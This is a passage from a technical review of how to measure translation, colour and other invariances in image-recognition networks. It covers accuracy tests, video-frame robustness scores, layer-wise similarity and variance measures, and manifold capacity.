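Biscione and Bowers suspected that the benefit came from random crops, which had shown the networks each photograph at many positions. To test this, they pre-trained four of the networks on fully translated versions of their simple data sets instead of ImageNet. Most networks that were pre-trained on one data set and then trained on another at one location performed far above chance across the canvas. VGG16, pre-trained on translated letters and then taught digits at one location, reached 96.8% accuracy. Pre-training on a complex data set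 worked well for a simple one, but networks pre-trained on Leek10 did poorly on everything else.

The pre-training also had to move every class across the whole canvas. With the upper-right quarter left empty, VGG16 later recognised a few letters there perfectly, including E and Z, but most only in part. In another version, up to 25 letters appeared everywhere and the rest appeared only in the upper-right quarter. The network never recognised the restricted letters anywhere else, even though it had seen most of the alphabet move. This is probably because position had become a clue to the class, since a letter outside that quarter could not be a restricted one. An experimenter measuring online invariance should therefore show all the classes at the same position, as the one-location tests do, so that position doesn't help to tell them apart.

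### When labelled training undoes the invariance

Fine-tuning damaged invariance even when the networks had no new objects to learn. Further training on the same ShapeNet objects at the left edge cut accuracy across the canvas from at least 95% to 79.56%, averaged over the four networks and their repetitions, while accuracy at the left edge stayed high. Accuracy on clothing fell in the same way. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to the networks learning to ignore the parts of the canvas that had become empty.

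To find out whether one-location training was destroying an invariance or the networks had never had one, they also compared the second-to-last layer's responses to shifted copies of the same item. On their scale, 1 means the responses to two shifted copies are identical, and 0 means they differ as much as the responses to two different items. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After pre-training on a translated data set, the average on data sets the networks had never seen was 0.83, and one-location training then lowered it. In *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), an earlier version of the work, Biscione and Bowers found that the similarity dropped to the untrained level when they fine-tuned VGG16 on the more complex data sets. Poor accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that pre-training failed to produce invariance.

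The ImageNet networks and the networks pre-trained on translated letters, clothes and objects all learned from class labels, so these experiments provide no evidence that an objective applied to unlabelled sequences can turn a transformation into invariance. They do bear on whether an invariance survives supervised training and whether it helps on a task, because both depend on what happens after pre-training. Fine-tuning adjusts whatever weights it starts from. If a labelled set confined to one position can erase a shift invariance learned from labels, there is no obvious reason why one learned from video would survive. The gap between 84% and 5% on the letters shows how much a surviving invariance can help. The size of the loss could still differ for networks pre-trained on video, so experimenters have to measure it in those networks.

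Fine-tuning doesn't affect all layers equally. In *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a twelve-layer transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, after supervised pre-training on ImageNet. For each of 500 test images, they searched for a second image that produced almost the same response in a given layer of the pre-trained network. They then checked whether the two images still produced similar responses in that layer after fine-tuning. If they didn't, the layer had lost an invariance.

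After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss of invariance was moderate in the first layers, smallest around the fifth and greatest in the last ones. A standard comparison of the two networks' responses to ordinary images missed the loss in the early layers, where it showed almost no change. Checking an invariance after fine-tuning therefore requires transformed images as well as ordinary ones. Some invariances of the deeper layers also appeared in shallower layers after fine-tuning, so an invariance missing from its original layer may still be present in another.

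Pre-trained invariance helps most when labels are scarce. When Speicher and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on a few labelled examples, the networks pre-trained with the matching transformations kept their advantage. The advantage shrank as the labelled set grew, because fine-tuning on many transformed examples comes close to training on the task from the start.

One way to avoid the problem is to train only a linear readout at one position, which tests online invariance without letting the labelled stage change the layer. In their study of novel objects, Biscione and Bowers avoided labelled training by using a five-way choice. They computed the network's response to a transformed object and to five candidates, one of which was another transformed image of the same object. The network was right if its response to that candidate was the most similar to its response to the transformed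 object, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two responses. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Networks that had trained on transformed objects from other classes scored about 90%, except on changes of viewpoint, where they scored about 70%. Fifty training objects were enough. Networks became invariant only to the kind of change they had trained on, except that training on brightness changes also made them tolerate contrast changes, and vice versa. Training on shifts didn't make them tolerate brightness changes, so a network that passes a position test may still fail a colour test. The five-way choice works on any frozen network, including one trained on unlabelled video, but it can't show whether a later labelled task would benefit.

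### Nearby frames and altered images

Artificial shifts on a black canvas are easy to control but don't resemble what a camera records. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) used neighbouring video frames as natural transformations in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* To build the test set ImageNet-Vid-Robust, they picked one random anchor frame from each video and collected up to ten frames on either side, covering about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people then checked each anchor-neighbour pair and rejected neighbours that had the wrong label or looked noticeably different from the anchor because of motion, blur or a new background. They kept 21,070 of 26,029 pairs, from 1,109 anchors.

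The test has two scores:

- pm-0 is the share of anchors that the network classifies correctly.
- pm-10 is the share of anchors for which the network classifies every accepted neighbour within ten frames correctly.

The name pm-10 stands for "plus or minus 10 frames". The score is strict because one wrong frame is enough to fail an anchor. If a network made independent mistakes on 1% of frames, it would get all 20 neighbours right for only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of anchors.

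A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 67.5% on pm-0 and 52.5% on pm-10, so for roughly one anchor in seven it recognised the object but failed on a frame that people judged to be almost the same. Fine-tuning on labelled frames from other videos raised the scores to 80.8% and 65.7%, but left the gap at 15 points. Training on video frames as separate labelled images therefore isn't enough to make a network's predictions steady from frame to frame. These results don't show whether an objective that uses the frames' closeness in time does better, but both scores have been reported for VITO, a method of pre-training on natural video.

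The gap between the scores can mislead when taken alone. A collapsed network that gives every image the same label has no gap. A milder case appears in Shankar and colleagues' second test set, built from YouTube videos. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks had a gap of 10.4 points and an ordinary ResNet-50 had one of 13.2, but their pm-10 scores were almost equal, at 43.2% and 43.8%. The resistant network had the smaller gap because it was worse on the anchors. Across 45 classifiers, pm-10 rose roughly in a straight line with pm-0, so it is better to compare a network's pm-10 with that of other networks with the same pm-0.

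Neighbouring frames can differ in motion, blur and viewpoint at once, so a high pm-10 can't be credited to one invariance. Corrupted or rearranged images separate these changes better. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) pre-trained a ResNet-50 without labels on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They compared their method, LooC, with a baseline, MoCo, a contrastive method that treats two augmented copies of an image as a positive pair. LooC has several output heads. One learns to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others stays sensitive to one augmentation while ignoring the rest.

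They then trained a linear readout on clean photographs and tested it without further training. On photographs of objects in unusual poses and settings, MoCo scored 29.2% and LooC with rotation as an extra augmentation scored 34.2%. On photographs damaged by effects such as noise, blur and weather, MoCo did better, scoring 48.2% against 42.7% for LooC with rotation. LooC with random texture changes instead of rotation scored 51.3% on the damaged images but only 30.1% on the unusual poses. Tolerance of one kind of change thus doesn't imply tolerance of another, and a single "robustness" average would hide this.

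The corresponding test for colour shifts the hue of the test images by increasing amounts and plots accuracy against the size of the shift. If the network is invariant, the curve stays flat. Accuracy should also start high, because a network that ignored the images entirely would give a flat curve too. The classes should be ones that colour doesn't define, such as chairs and bottles.

Averages over random transformations can miss rare but serious failures. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, searched instead for the smallest geometric transformation that changes a classifier's answer. Their algorithm, ManiFool, finds the small rotation, shift or distortion that would most weaken the current answer, applies it to the image, and repeats until the answer changes. The network's invariance score is the size of the total transformation, averaged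 over many images. In one example, a transformation too small for a person to notice made AlexNet classify a horse as a basset hound. A classifier that never changes its answer would get the best possible score, so this measure also has to be read alongside ordinary accuracy.

### What an invariance costs

A network scores higher on all of these tests if it discards information. To measure how much this hurts performance elsewhere, an experimenter adds a task that needs the discarded property, such as locating the parts of a face after training for position invariance, or naming flowers after training for colour invariance.

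Rotation is the clearest case. Xiao and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict which of four orientations a photograph was in. With features from MoCo trained without rotation augmentation, the readout was right 61.1% of the time. Adding rotation reduced this to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Object classification accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%, so testing that task alone would have missed the much larger drop on orientation. LooC with rotation reached 65.2% on orientation and 80.2% on objects, which shows that a network can keep orientation information if the training objective favours keeping it.

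Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, tested invariance to position and colour by pre-training three copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a newer version of MoCo. One copy used only spatial augmentations (crops and flips), one used only appearance augmentations (colour changes, conversion to grey and blur), and one used both. They then froze the networks and trained linear readouts on several tasks. The object and flower results below are accuracies. The face results, for predicting the positions of facial landmarks, are R² values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average position.

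| Frozen network | CIFAR-10 objects | Flower species | Facial landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Crops and flips | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour changes and blur | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

Comparing networks that differ in only one ingredient shows that colour changes and blur did no net harm to flower recognition, since adding them to crops and flips raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83. Adding crops and flips to colour changes and blur did harm landmark prediction, lowering the score from 0.68 to 0.47. The network trained on colour changes and blur alone does no better on flowers than random weights, but this doesn't show that colour invariance ruined flower recognition, because that network differs from the one trained on crops and flips both in having colour changes and in lacking crops.

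The colour changes did remove colour information, though. When Ericsson and Gouk predicted the properties of computer-rendered scenes from the networks' responses, they recovered an object's colour with an R² of 0.93 from the network trained on crops and flips and 0.56 from the one trained on colour changes. For the spotlight's colour, the values were 0.91 and 0.22. Crops and flips had a much smaller effect on position, with an R² of 0.89 for an object's horizontal position, against 0.94 for the network trained on colour changes. The readout was nonlinear, so it could recover information that a linear readout would miss.

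Xiao and colleagues give some further evidence on colour. Compared with the MoCo baseline, LooC with separate heads for colour and rotation raised accuracy from 36.2% to 44.0% on 1,010 species of plants and animals, and from 36.7% to 39.6% on 200 species of bird. They also trained a version with heads for colour, rotation and texture, and gave the readout different combinations of heads. With only the head invariant to all the augmentations, accuracy on the 1,010 species was 38.5%. Adding the colour-sensitive head raised this to 42.9%, but adding the rotation head instead gave 41.4% and adding the texture head gave 43.0%, so much of the gain may come from giving the readout more features. The claim that colour invariance harms species recognition is therefore plausible but less well supported than the claim for rotation, and a new test should include a task that requires identifying colour.

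A network can also lose information that no one meant to remove. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network, with labels, to classify the photographs. A readout could then identify which of ten objects had been pasted only 15% of the time, compared with 56% for a network trained on the same photographs without the objects. The first network had learned to ignore the objects because they were present during training but irrelevant to the labels. Similarly, a network trained to name the pasted objects classified the photographs behind them with only 13% accuracy. Pre-training on video may also discard whatever changes too fast for a slowness objective to keep.

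Video experiments can also measure how much accuracy a model loses by being invariant to time. Sun and colleagues used short clips of people handling objects, in which the order of events defines many of the 174 actions. Clips of picking something up and putting it down, for example, can contain much the same frames in opposite orders. They found that information about time shifts was especially helpful on such fine-grained actions. A test of video pre-training could include a task of this kind alongside those for position and colour.

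### A short protocol

1. **Correct for chance.** Accuracy can be rescaled as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, much as Biscione and Bowers did in their 2020 experiments. An accuracy of 55% becomes 0.5 with ten classes but only 0.1 with two.

2. **Include an untrained network.** It should have the same architecture and go through the same labelled stage. Chance is too low a bar: in Ericsson and Gouk's tests, a readout on random weights reached 55% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and DenseNet-121 recognised items at new positions with no pre-training at all.

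3. **Repeat everything with several seeds.** Each repetition should start from new random weights and include the pre-training, because repeating only the readout hides the variation between pre-trained networks. Even with three repetitions, the 84% for VGG16 on letters came with a spread of about 3 points. The number of test images sets a separate limit, and with ImageNet-Vid-Robust's 1,109 anchors the 95% interval around a score is about 3 points on either side.

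4. **Retest after fine-tuning.** The full set of positions or colours, and the task that needs the discarded property, should come both before and after the labelled stage. If accuracy on transformed images is high before and low after, the labelled stage removed the invariance. If it is low both times, the pre-training probably never produced it.

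## Measuring how much each layer's response changes

Comparing each layer's responses before and after a change to the input can locate the layer where an invariance arises or disappears, which an accuracy test can't do because it compares only the whole network's answers. This comparison also doesn't change the weights, so unlike fine-tuning, it can't erase the invariance it measures.

### Recording the responses

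*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) arranges the recorded activations in one table per unit, where a unit is a single number in a layer's response. Each row is an image, each column is a transformation, and each cell holds the unit's activation for that image under that transformation. Filling the tables takes five steps.

1. Choose n images of objects that the network never trained on, and m transformations, such as 24 shifts plus no shift at all.
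2. Apply each transformation to the image itself, never to the response of a middle layer.
3. Freeze the weights and switch steps such as batch normalisation to their test setting, so that the response to one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.
4. Run all n × m copies through the network and record every layer's response, counting the pixels as layer 0.
5. Repeat with an untrained network of the same architecture.

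The copies should differ only in the intended way. For example, rotating a square photograph leaves empty corners, and a unit may respond to those corners instead of the rotation. Kvinge and colleagues therefore cut every image to a circle first, and Quiroga and colleagues filled the borders of shrunken images with reflections of the picture.

Storage is the main practical limit. The first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 outputs 64 × 112 × 112 values per photograph, or about 3.2 megabytes, so 200 images under 25 transformations would take 16 gigabytes for that layer alone. Measures based on averages and variances avoid this, because a program can update them batch by batch and discard the activations. The table of images and transformations can also be small. For Quiroga and colleagues' main score, 24 images and 24 transformations gave values within about 11% of those from 2,304 of each,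 and 385 of each came within 1.5%.

### Pooling before comparing

Many experimenters average each channel's map over all positions before comparing two responses, which makes the data much smaller. In position tests, this averaging alone can make a response look invariant. Suppose a channel's map is [1,0,0,0] when the object is on the left and [0,1,0,0] after it moves one step to the right. The cosine similarity of the two maps (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0. After averaging, both maps become 0.25, and the response looks perfectly invariant. This can happen even in an untrained convolutional layer without stride.

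Averaging can also hide a change of colour. If a new hue raises a channel's activation in one half of the image and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average stays the same.

Comparing the maps position by position has the opposite drawback, because it penalizes a layer whose activity simply moves with the object. The right form depends on what will use the layer's output. ResNet-18 averages its last maps before classifying, so the averaged response is the relevant one for that layer. For earlier layers, it is safer to report both forms and to credit pre-training only with the invariance beyond what the untrained network shows under the same averaging.

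Quiroga and colleagues offer a compromise for convolutional layers, which is to compute the variance of the activation at each position and then average the variances instead of the activations. In the example above, the averaged activation has a variance of 0, but the average of the four variances is 0.25, so the movement still affects the measure.

### Similarity within and between objects

A simple measure for a whole layer is the cosine similarity between its response to an object and its response to a transformed copy. High values can be misleading, since two responses such as (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity of 0.995 merely because both units are always active. Biscione and Bowers therefore compute two averages for each amount of transformation:

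I = average similarity between an object and a transformed copy of the same object

U = average similarity between an object and a transformed copy of a different object

corrected invariance = (I − U) / (1 − U)

As on their scale for shifted items, 1 means full invariance and 0 means that two views of one object differ as much as views of two different objects do. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

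| Layer | Same object (I) | Different objects (U) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Layer P has the higher raw similarity but is less useful for telling objects apart. Its average similarity between two views of the same object is only 0.05 higher than between different objects, so if individual pairs vary by about that much, many pairs of different objects will look more alike than two views of the same one. In layer Q the gap is 0.60, and a classifier that picks the most similar known object will rarely be wrong.

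Biscione and Bowers found an extreme version of layer P in an untrained VGG11, an eleven-layer convolutional network. The network responded similarly to an object and its transformed copies, but it also responded similarly to different objects, and the correction removed the apparent invariance. The corrected score becomes unreliable as U approaches 1. With I = 0.99, raising U from 0.98 to 0.985 lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.33, so a paper should report I and U alongside it.

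### Six changes on synthetic objects

Biscione and Bowers used the corrected score in the same study as their five-way choice test. They took 250 objects from each of ten ShapeNet classes and rendered them without texture on a black background. The six transformations included shifts and changes of viewpoint. To change the viewpoint, they moved the camera to 90 positions on a sphere around each object.

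Seven standard networks, including AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, learned the ten classes from labels. An eighth, a modified VGG11, learned without class labels, only judging whether two images matched. The experimenters trained each network once per transformation, and once on objects in a fixed pose as a control. For ten new classes, they then measured the corrected similarity at the last layer between a standard view of each object and views transformed by increasing amounts.

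Networks that had trained on a transformation kept a high score across most of its range, while the controls' scores fell sharply even for small changes. The network trained without class labels was about as invariant as the others, so the invariance came from seeing objects transformed rather than from learning their names. Some controls had high raw similarity under shifts or changes of viewpoint, but they also responded alike to different objects, such as a car rotated by 90 degrees and a horse rotated by 5.

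The same/different network could also judge pairs of new objects directly, where guessing would be right half the time.

| New objects | Training | Shift | Rotation | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, new classes | With the transformation | 95.0% | 96.6% | 82.7% |
| Rendered, new classes | Fixed pose | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Photographs of real objects | With the transformation | 93.3% | 92.9% | 66.7% |
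| Photographs of real objects | Fixed pose | 51.4% | 51.9% | 53.8% |

Invariance to shifts and rotations carried over almost fully to grey-scale photographs, but invariance to viewpoint carried over only partly. A new viewpoint reveals surfaces that were hidden before, so the network can't compute the new image from the old one as it could for a shift.

When Biscione and Bowers replaced the cosine with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two responses, the networks appeared less invariant, although those trained on transformed objects still scored clearly higher than the controls. Brightness and contrast changes tend to make the whole response stronger or weaker, which changes its length but not its direction. The cosine ignores length, which is reasonable if the later classifier mostly depends on direction. But it would hide any information about position that a layer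 stores in the strength of its response, as Wiskott's theory predicts some slow outputs do.

### Representational dissimilarity matrices

Averages such as I and U discard the pattern of similarities among individual images. A representational dissimilarity matrix keeps it. The matrix has one row and one column per image, and each cell holds a measure of how differently the layer responds to the two images, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For two objects at two positions, the illustrative layer Q gives this matrix:

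| | A left | A right | B left | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A left** | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **A right** | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **B left** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **B right** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |

When the images are sorted by object, the matrix for an invariant layer has blocks of small values along the diagonal. In a layer that encodes mainly position, the small values would instead appear for the pairs A left and B left, and A right and B right. Small values everywhere indicate collapse.

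Researchers often compare two such matrices by correlating their cells, which is called representational similarity analysis. One matrix can cover objects at the top of the canvas and the other the same objects at the bottom. A match shows that the layer arranges the objects consistently, which is weaker than invariance. For example, if moving every object down adds the same vector to every response, the Euclidean distances between responses stay the same, so the two matrices are identical even though every response has changed.

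Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam made this comparison in 2021 and found little agreement between the two matrices in a wide range of convolutional networks. Biscione and Bowers suspect that the Euclidean distance and the networks' ordinary ImageNet training caused the low agreement. They expect better agreement after training on fully shifted objects, but did not test this.

### Distance from the average response

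Kvinge and colleagues measure how far the responses to an object's transformed copies lie from their own average. With h̄(x) for the average response over all transformed copies of image x,

deviation = (1/M) × average over x and t of ‖h(t(x)) − h̄(x)‖,

where the double bars denote Euclidean length and M is the average distance between the responses to randomly chosen images. Lower values mean more invariance. If the copies lie 2 units from their average and random images lie 10 units apart, the deviation is 0.2.

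Dividing by M removes the effect of a layer's arbitrary scale. Without this division, doubling every response in a layer and halving the weights of the classifier after it would double the deviation, even though the network's answers would not change. Dividing by M also gives a better score to a layer that places the copies close together relative to other images.

Kvinge and colleagues also apply their measure to the network's output, comparing the predicted class probabilities for each copy with their average. The two versions can give conflicting results. On images unlike the training digits, untrained networks had much less invariant features than trained ones under 45-degree rotations, but more invariant output probabilities. An untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities for every input, so its output hardly changes with rotation or anything else.

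The correction by M can also reverse a comparison. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks whose layers are equivariant to rotation by design. On a cosine version of the score, the ordinary networks were less invariant before the correction and more invariant after it. This is probably because the equivariant networks placed copies of one image closer together, while the ordinary ones spread different images further apart. Both matter to a classifier, and you can't tell from the corrected score alone which of them changed.

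Their experiment on pre-trained weights shows that pre-training does not always add invariance. They trained four architectures, including ResNet-50 and AlexNet, to classify ships in overhead photographs, where a ship can point in any direction. Five copies of each started from ImageNet weights and five from random ones, and they measured the deviation under eight rotations every 200 training steps. The networks that started from random weights had features that were more invariant to rotation. Their invariance declined slightly during training, while that of the pre-trained networks rose slightly. At the output, neither group was clearly more invariant.

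Kvinge and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet did little to make the pre-trained networks ignore rotation, because its dogs and vehicles are rarely upside down. The pre-trained networks still tended to be slightly more accurate. By contrast, Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks more invariant to small deformations of an image tend to classify better. The two results are compatible because the relationship between invariance and accuracy depends on the transformation and on what else the network has learned. They imply that pre-training on video without rotation might leave a network less tolerant of rotation than one with no pre-training.

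### Whether position is lost or only moved

A large deviation under shifts may mean that the layer scrambled its response, or that the response moved along with the object, as an equivariant layer's does. To distinguish these cases, Kvinge and colleagues shift or rotate each channel of the response to the original image in the same way as the image, then compute its cosine similarity with the response to the transformed image. This method requires knowing what the transformation should do to the response, which is clear for a shift but not for a change of hue.

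Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, avoid this requirement. They turn a layer's response to a batch of images into a table with one row per position and one column for each combination of image and channel, and make a second table from the responses to the transformed images. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds weighted sums of the rows in one table that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the rows in the other. The equivariance score is the average correlation, which is high if a linear rule links the two tables. For a high invariance score, the weights must also agree, so that the same positions contribute in the same way before and after the transformation.

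In a ResNet-18 that Lin and colleagues trained with labels on small photographs, the equivariance score under small shifts, rotations and size changes was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose. Both patterns settled within the first ten passes through the training data. Adding the same kinds of transformation to the training images raised the last layer's invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. Pre-training can therefore increase invariance without losing information about position, so both invariance and equivariance should be measured.

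Invariance scores are best compared within one architecture because they differ widely between architectures. In an ImageNet-trained vision transformer, the score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at every depth, while a convolutional ResNet-101 reached 0.14 at its last layer.

### The variance of single units

Scores for single units can show whether a few units carry an invariance or the whole layer does. Quiroga and colleagues compute two variances from each unit's table of images and transformations:

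- The transformation variance, TV, is the variance along each row (one image, all transformations), averaged over the rows.
- The sample variance, SV, is the variance down each column (one transformation, all images), averaged over the columns.

The score is the ratio NV = TV / SV. It is 0 for an invariant unit, and 1 if transforming an image changes the activation as much as swapping it for another image. Two made-up units, tested on two objects at three positions, show the difference.

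| Unit | Object A at positions 1, 2, 3 | Object B at positions 1, 2, 3 | TV | SV | NV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity unit | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Position unit | 6, 3, 0 | 5, 3, 1 | 6.5 | 0.33 | 19.5 |

A unit that always gives the same output has TV = SV = 0. Quiroga and colleagues set its score to 1, so a collapsed layer doesn't count as invariant. For a whole channel, they average TV and SV over all positions before dividing, because the ratio at a single position can vary widely.

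Small convolutional networks trained on digits or photographs scored as more invariant when their training included more rotation, scaling or shifting. Most of the change was in the fully connected layers near the output. The pattern over the layers was very stable across 30 networks that started from different random weights, but it changed with the dataset and the kind of transformation. An experimenter should therefore compare two networks only on the same images and transformations.

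Measures of single units can miss an invariance that appears only when units are combined. Suppose one unit outputs i + p and another i − p, where i depends on the object's identity and p on its position. Both outputs vary with position, but their sum, 2i, does not, and a linear readout could use it. Measures of whether a layer separates the objects can detect this invariance.

### How often a unit fires

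An older approach reduces each activation to whether a unit responds strongly or not. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, say that a unit fires when its activation passes a threshold, which they set so that it fires on about 1% of random inputs. That percentage is its global firing rate G. They then take the inputs that excite the unit most, transform them, and find the fraction L of the transformed versions on which it still fires. The score is

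S = L / G.

A unit that fires on 60% of the transformed versions scores 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. Dividing by G prevents a unit that fires on everything from scoring well, since its L and G would both be 1, giving a score of 1. Goodfellow and colleagues average the score over only the highest-scoring units in a layer, such as the top 20%, because a good network may use some units for identity and others for position.

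One of their tests replaced artificial transformations with natural video, treating the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later as transformed versions of an image patch. The films were shot at 60 frames a second, and separate films contained mainly shifts, rotations in the image plane, or rotations in depth. The networks were trained without labels on still photographs, so any invariance came from the photographs and the architecture. In a two-layer network with built-in pooling, the invariance score rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second for shifts, and from 10.7 to 19.3 for rotation in depth. Networks without pooling improved only slightly with depth.

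Purushwalkam and Gupta changed the score to reward units that identify classes. With ten equally common classes, a perfect detector for one class should fire on 10% of the images. A threshold that lets it fire on only 1% of images would limit it to a tenth of its own class, which could lower its score. They therefore set the threshold for each class y so that the unit fires on a fraction of images equal to the fraction in that class. They compute the firing rate L_y over the transformed images of the class, divide it by G_y, average this ratio over the best units for each class, and average the results over the classes. They report the final score as a percentage of the highest possible score.

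With the ten best units per class, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels scored 89.5 for invariance to viewpoint, and MoCo, trained on the same images without labels, scored 85.2. MoCo scored higher for partly hidden objects, at 84.2 against 80.9. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute this to MoCo's training crops, which often show only part of an object. They later applied the score to networks trained on video.

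For changes in the colour of the lighting, all three networks tested scored above 99.6. Scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish the networks, so an experimenter studying colour would need a harder test or a larger share of the units.

Quiroga and colleagues object that firing is a poor description of units in modern networks, whose activations vary continuously. In their tests, Goodfellow and colleagues' score often rated networks as *less* invariant after training on transformed images. This may be partly because Quiroga's group, to save memory, estimated the thresholds from a normal distribution instead of the recorded activations. The variance ratio is the safer default, but a firing score with class-dependent thresholds is still useful for testing whether a few units reliably detect a class.

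### Searching for changes that a network ignores

All these measures require a list of transformations, and a network may ignore changes that nobody thought to include. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for such changes instead. They start from a reference image x* that strongly excites a unit, often the output unit for a class such as "cup". An image generator then produces candidates, and an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best ones, pursues two goals at once:

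- make ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖ large, where h is the response of a chosen earlier layer
- make |a(x) − a(x*)| small, where a is the activation of the unit

The images found this way produce very different activations in the chosen layer but a similar response in the unit, so the processing between the layer and the unit must discard the difference.

Tausani and colleagues applied the search to 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. When they maximised the difference in the pixels, the images changed mainly in luminance and contrast. When they maximised it in a middle layer, texture and colour changed most, and in a deep layer, the object appeared from another viewpoint or in several copies. These descriptions are approximate, but a classifier could identify the layer used in the search from the images with over 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The pattern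 is plausible for a network that discards simple variations in early layers and complex ones in late layers.

The pixel search found images that were further from the reference than any of the shifted, rotated or resized images the experimenters tried, but that reduced the unit's activation less than the most extreme of those did. Activation still fell by 34% on average, so the images show tolerance rather than exact invariance. The generator's training on natural images also limits what the search can find.

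Tolerating a change is useful only if the object remains recognisable. Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort images from the search into 12 categories. People recognised images from the attack-resistant network more often than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but the advantage shrank as the search moved to deeper layers. An ordinary network's output unit can therefore respond strongly to images in which people no longer see the object. The corrected similarity scores can't detect this problem if the test contains only shifts and colour changes, so a similar search could complement them after pre-training on video.

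## Measuring whether objects become separable at each layer

A layer's response to an object can change a great deal without making the object harder to recognise. Suppose a layer with two units responds to object A with (1, p) and to object B with (−1, p), where p is the object's position, from −10 to 10. A's responses at the two ends of the range, (1, −10) and (1, 10), have a cosine similarity of −0.98, while the responses to A and B at the same end have a similarity of 0.98. With positions chosen at random, the corrected similarity score is only about 0.16. A linear readout can still always separate the two objects, because the first unit is positive for A and negative for B at every position.

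An object manifold is the set of a layer's responses to all transformed versions of one object. In this example, the two manifolds are parallel line segments of length 20, a distance of 2 apart, and a straight line fits between them. In a layer with more than two units, the boundary is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) develops a theory of when such a boundary exists. The theory was motivated by the brain, where even late sensory stages respond to an object's position and size, although later areas can still identify the object.

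A boundary between two classes can exist and still be hard for a classifier to find. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, illustrate this with two classes whose responses form parallel clouds in a plane. If the centres are 4 units apart and each cloud has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 along the line joining them, the best readout is right 97.7% of the time, however far the clouds extend sideways. By Chou and colleagues' formula, a readout whose direction is wrong by 45 degrees is also right 97.7% of the time when the sideways spread is 0.1, but 92% of the time when it is 1 and 58% when it is 10. A classifier trained on few labels is unlikely to find exactly the best direction, so it would do better with the narrow clouds.

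### Capacity and its bounds

Manifold capacity measures how easily a layer separates objects. The test takes P objects and a layer with N features, and randomly assigns each object to one of two groups with equal probability. It then checks whether a hyperplane can separate all views of the objects in one group from all views of those in the other. As P/N increases, the test goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, and the capacity, α_c, is the value of P/N at which this change occurs. Its inverse is the number of features the layer needs per object.

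Dividing by the number of features matters because a test of separability alone would favour wide layers. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* describes how the probability of separating two classes rises with the number of feature dimensions.

The highest possible capacity is 2. A layer reaches it if it is fully invariant, so that each object's manifold is a single point, and if the points have no special arrangement. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, also give a lower bound for a test with M views of each object. In the worst case, the views of one object have nothing in common, and the layer has to separate M × P unrelated points. It can do so while M × P is less than 2N, which gives a capacity of 2/M. The capacity therefore lies between

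2/M ≤ α_c ≤ 2.

The lower bound on capacity is 2/M, where M is the number of views per object. With 20 views, the bound is 0.1, or ten features per object. Twenty unrelated pictures given the same label would also produce a capacity of 0.1, so that value is no evidence that a layer groups the views of an object. With 100 views, the bound is 0.02, and a capacity of 0.1 would be five times the bound. Capacities from tests with different numbers of views are therefore comparable only after dividing each by its own bound.

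Capacity can be well above the lower bound even if the responses vary without limit. Suppose each object's responses fill an entire D-dimensional flat subspace. The hyperplane then has to be parallel to all D directions of every object, which uses up PD of the N dimensions. The remaining N − PD dimensions can separate 2(N − PD) points. Setting this number equal to P gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). When D is 2, the capacity is 0.4, or two and a half features per object.

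### Radius and dimension

Chung and colleagues explain capacity by the size and shape of the manifolds. The weights of the best separating hyperplane are a weighted sum of points, with at most one point from each manifold or from the region that its points enclose. They call these anchor points. If the other objects change or the coin tosses come out differently, the hyperplane tilts and the anchor point moves. The spread of an object's anchor points over many such changes gives two measures:

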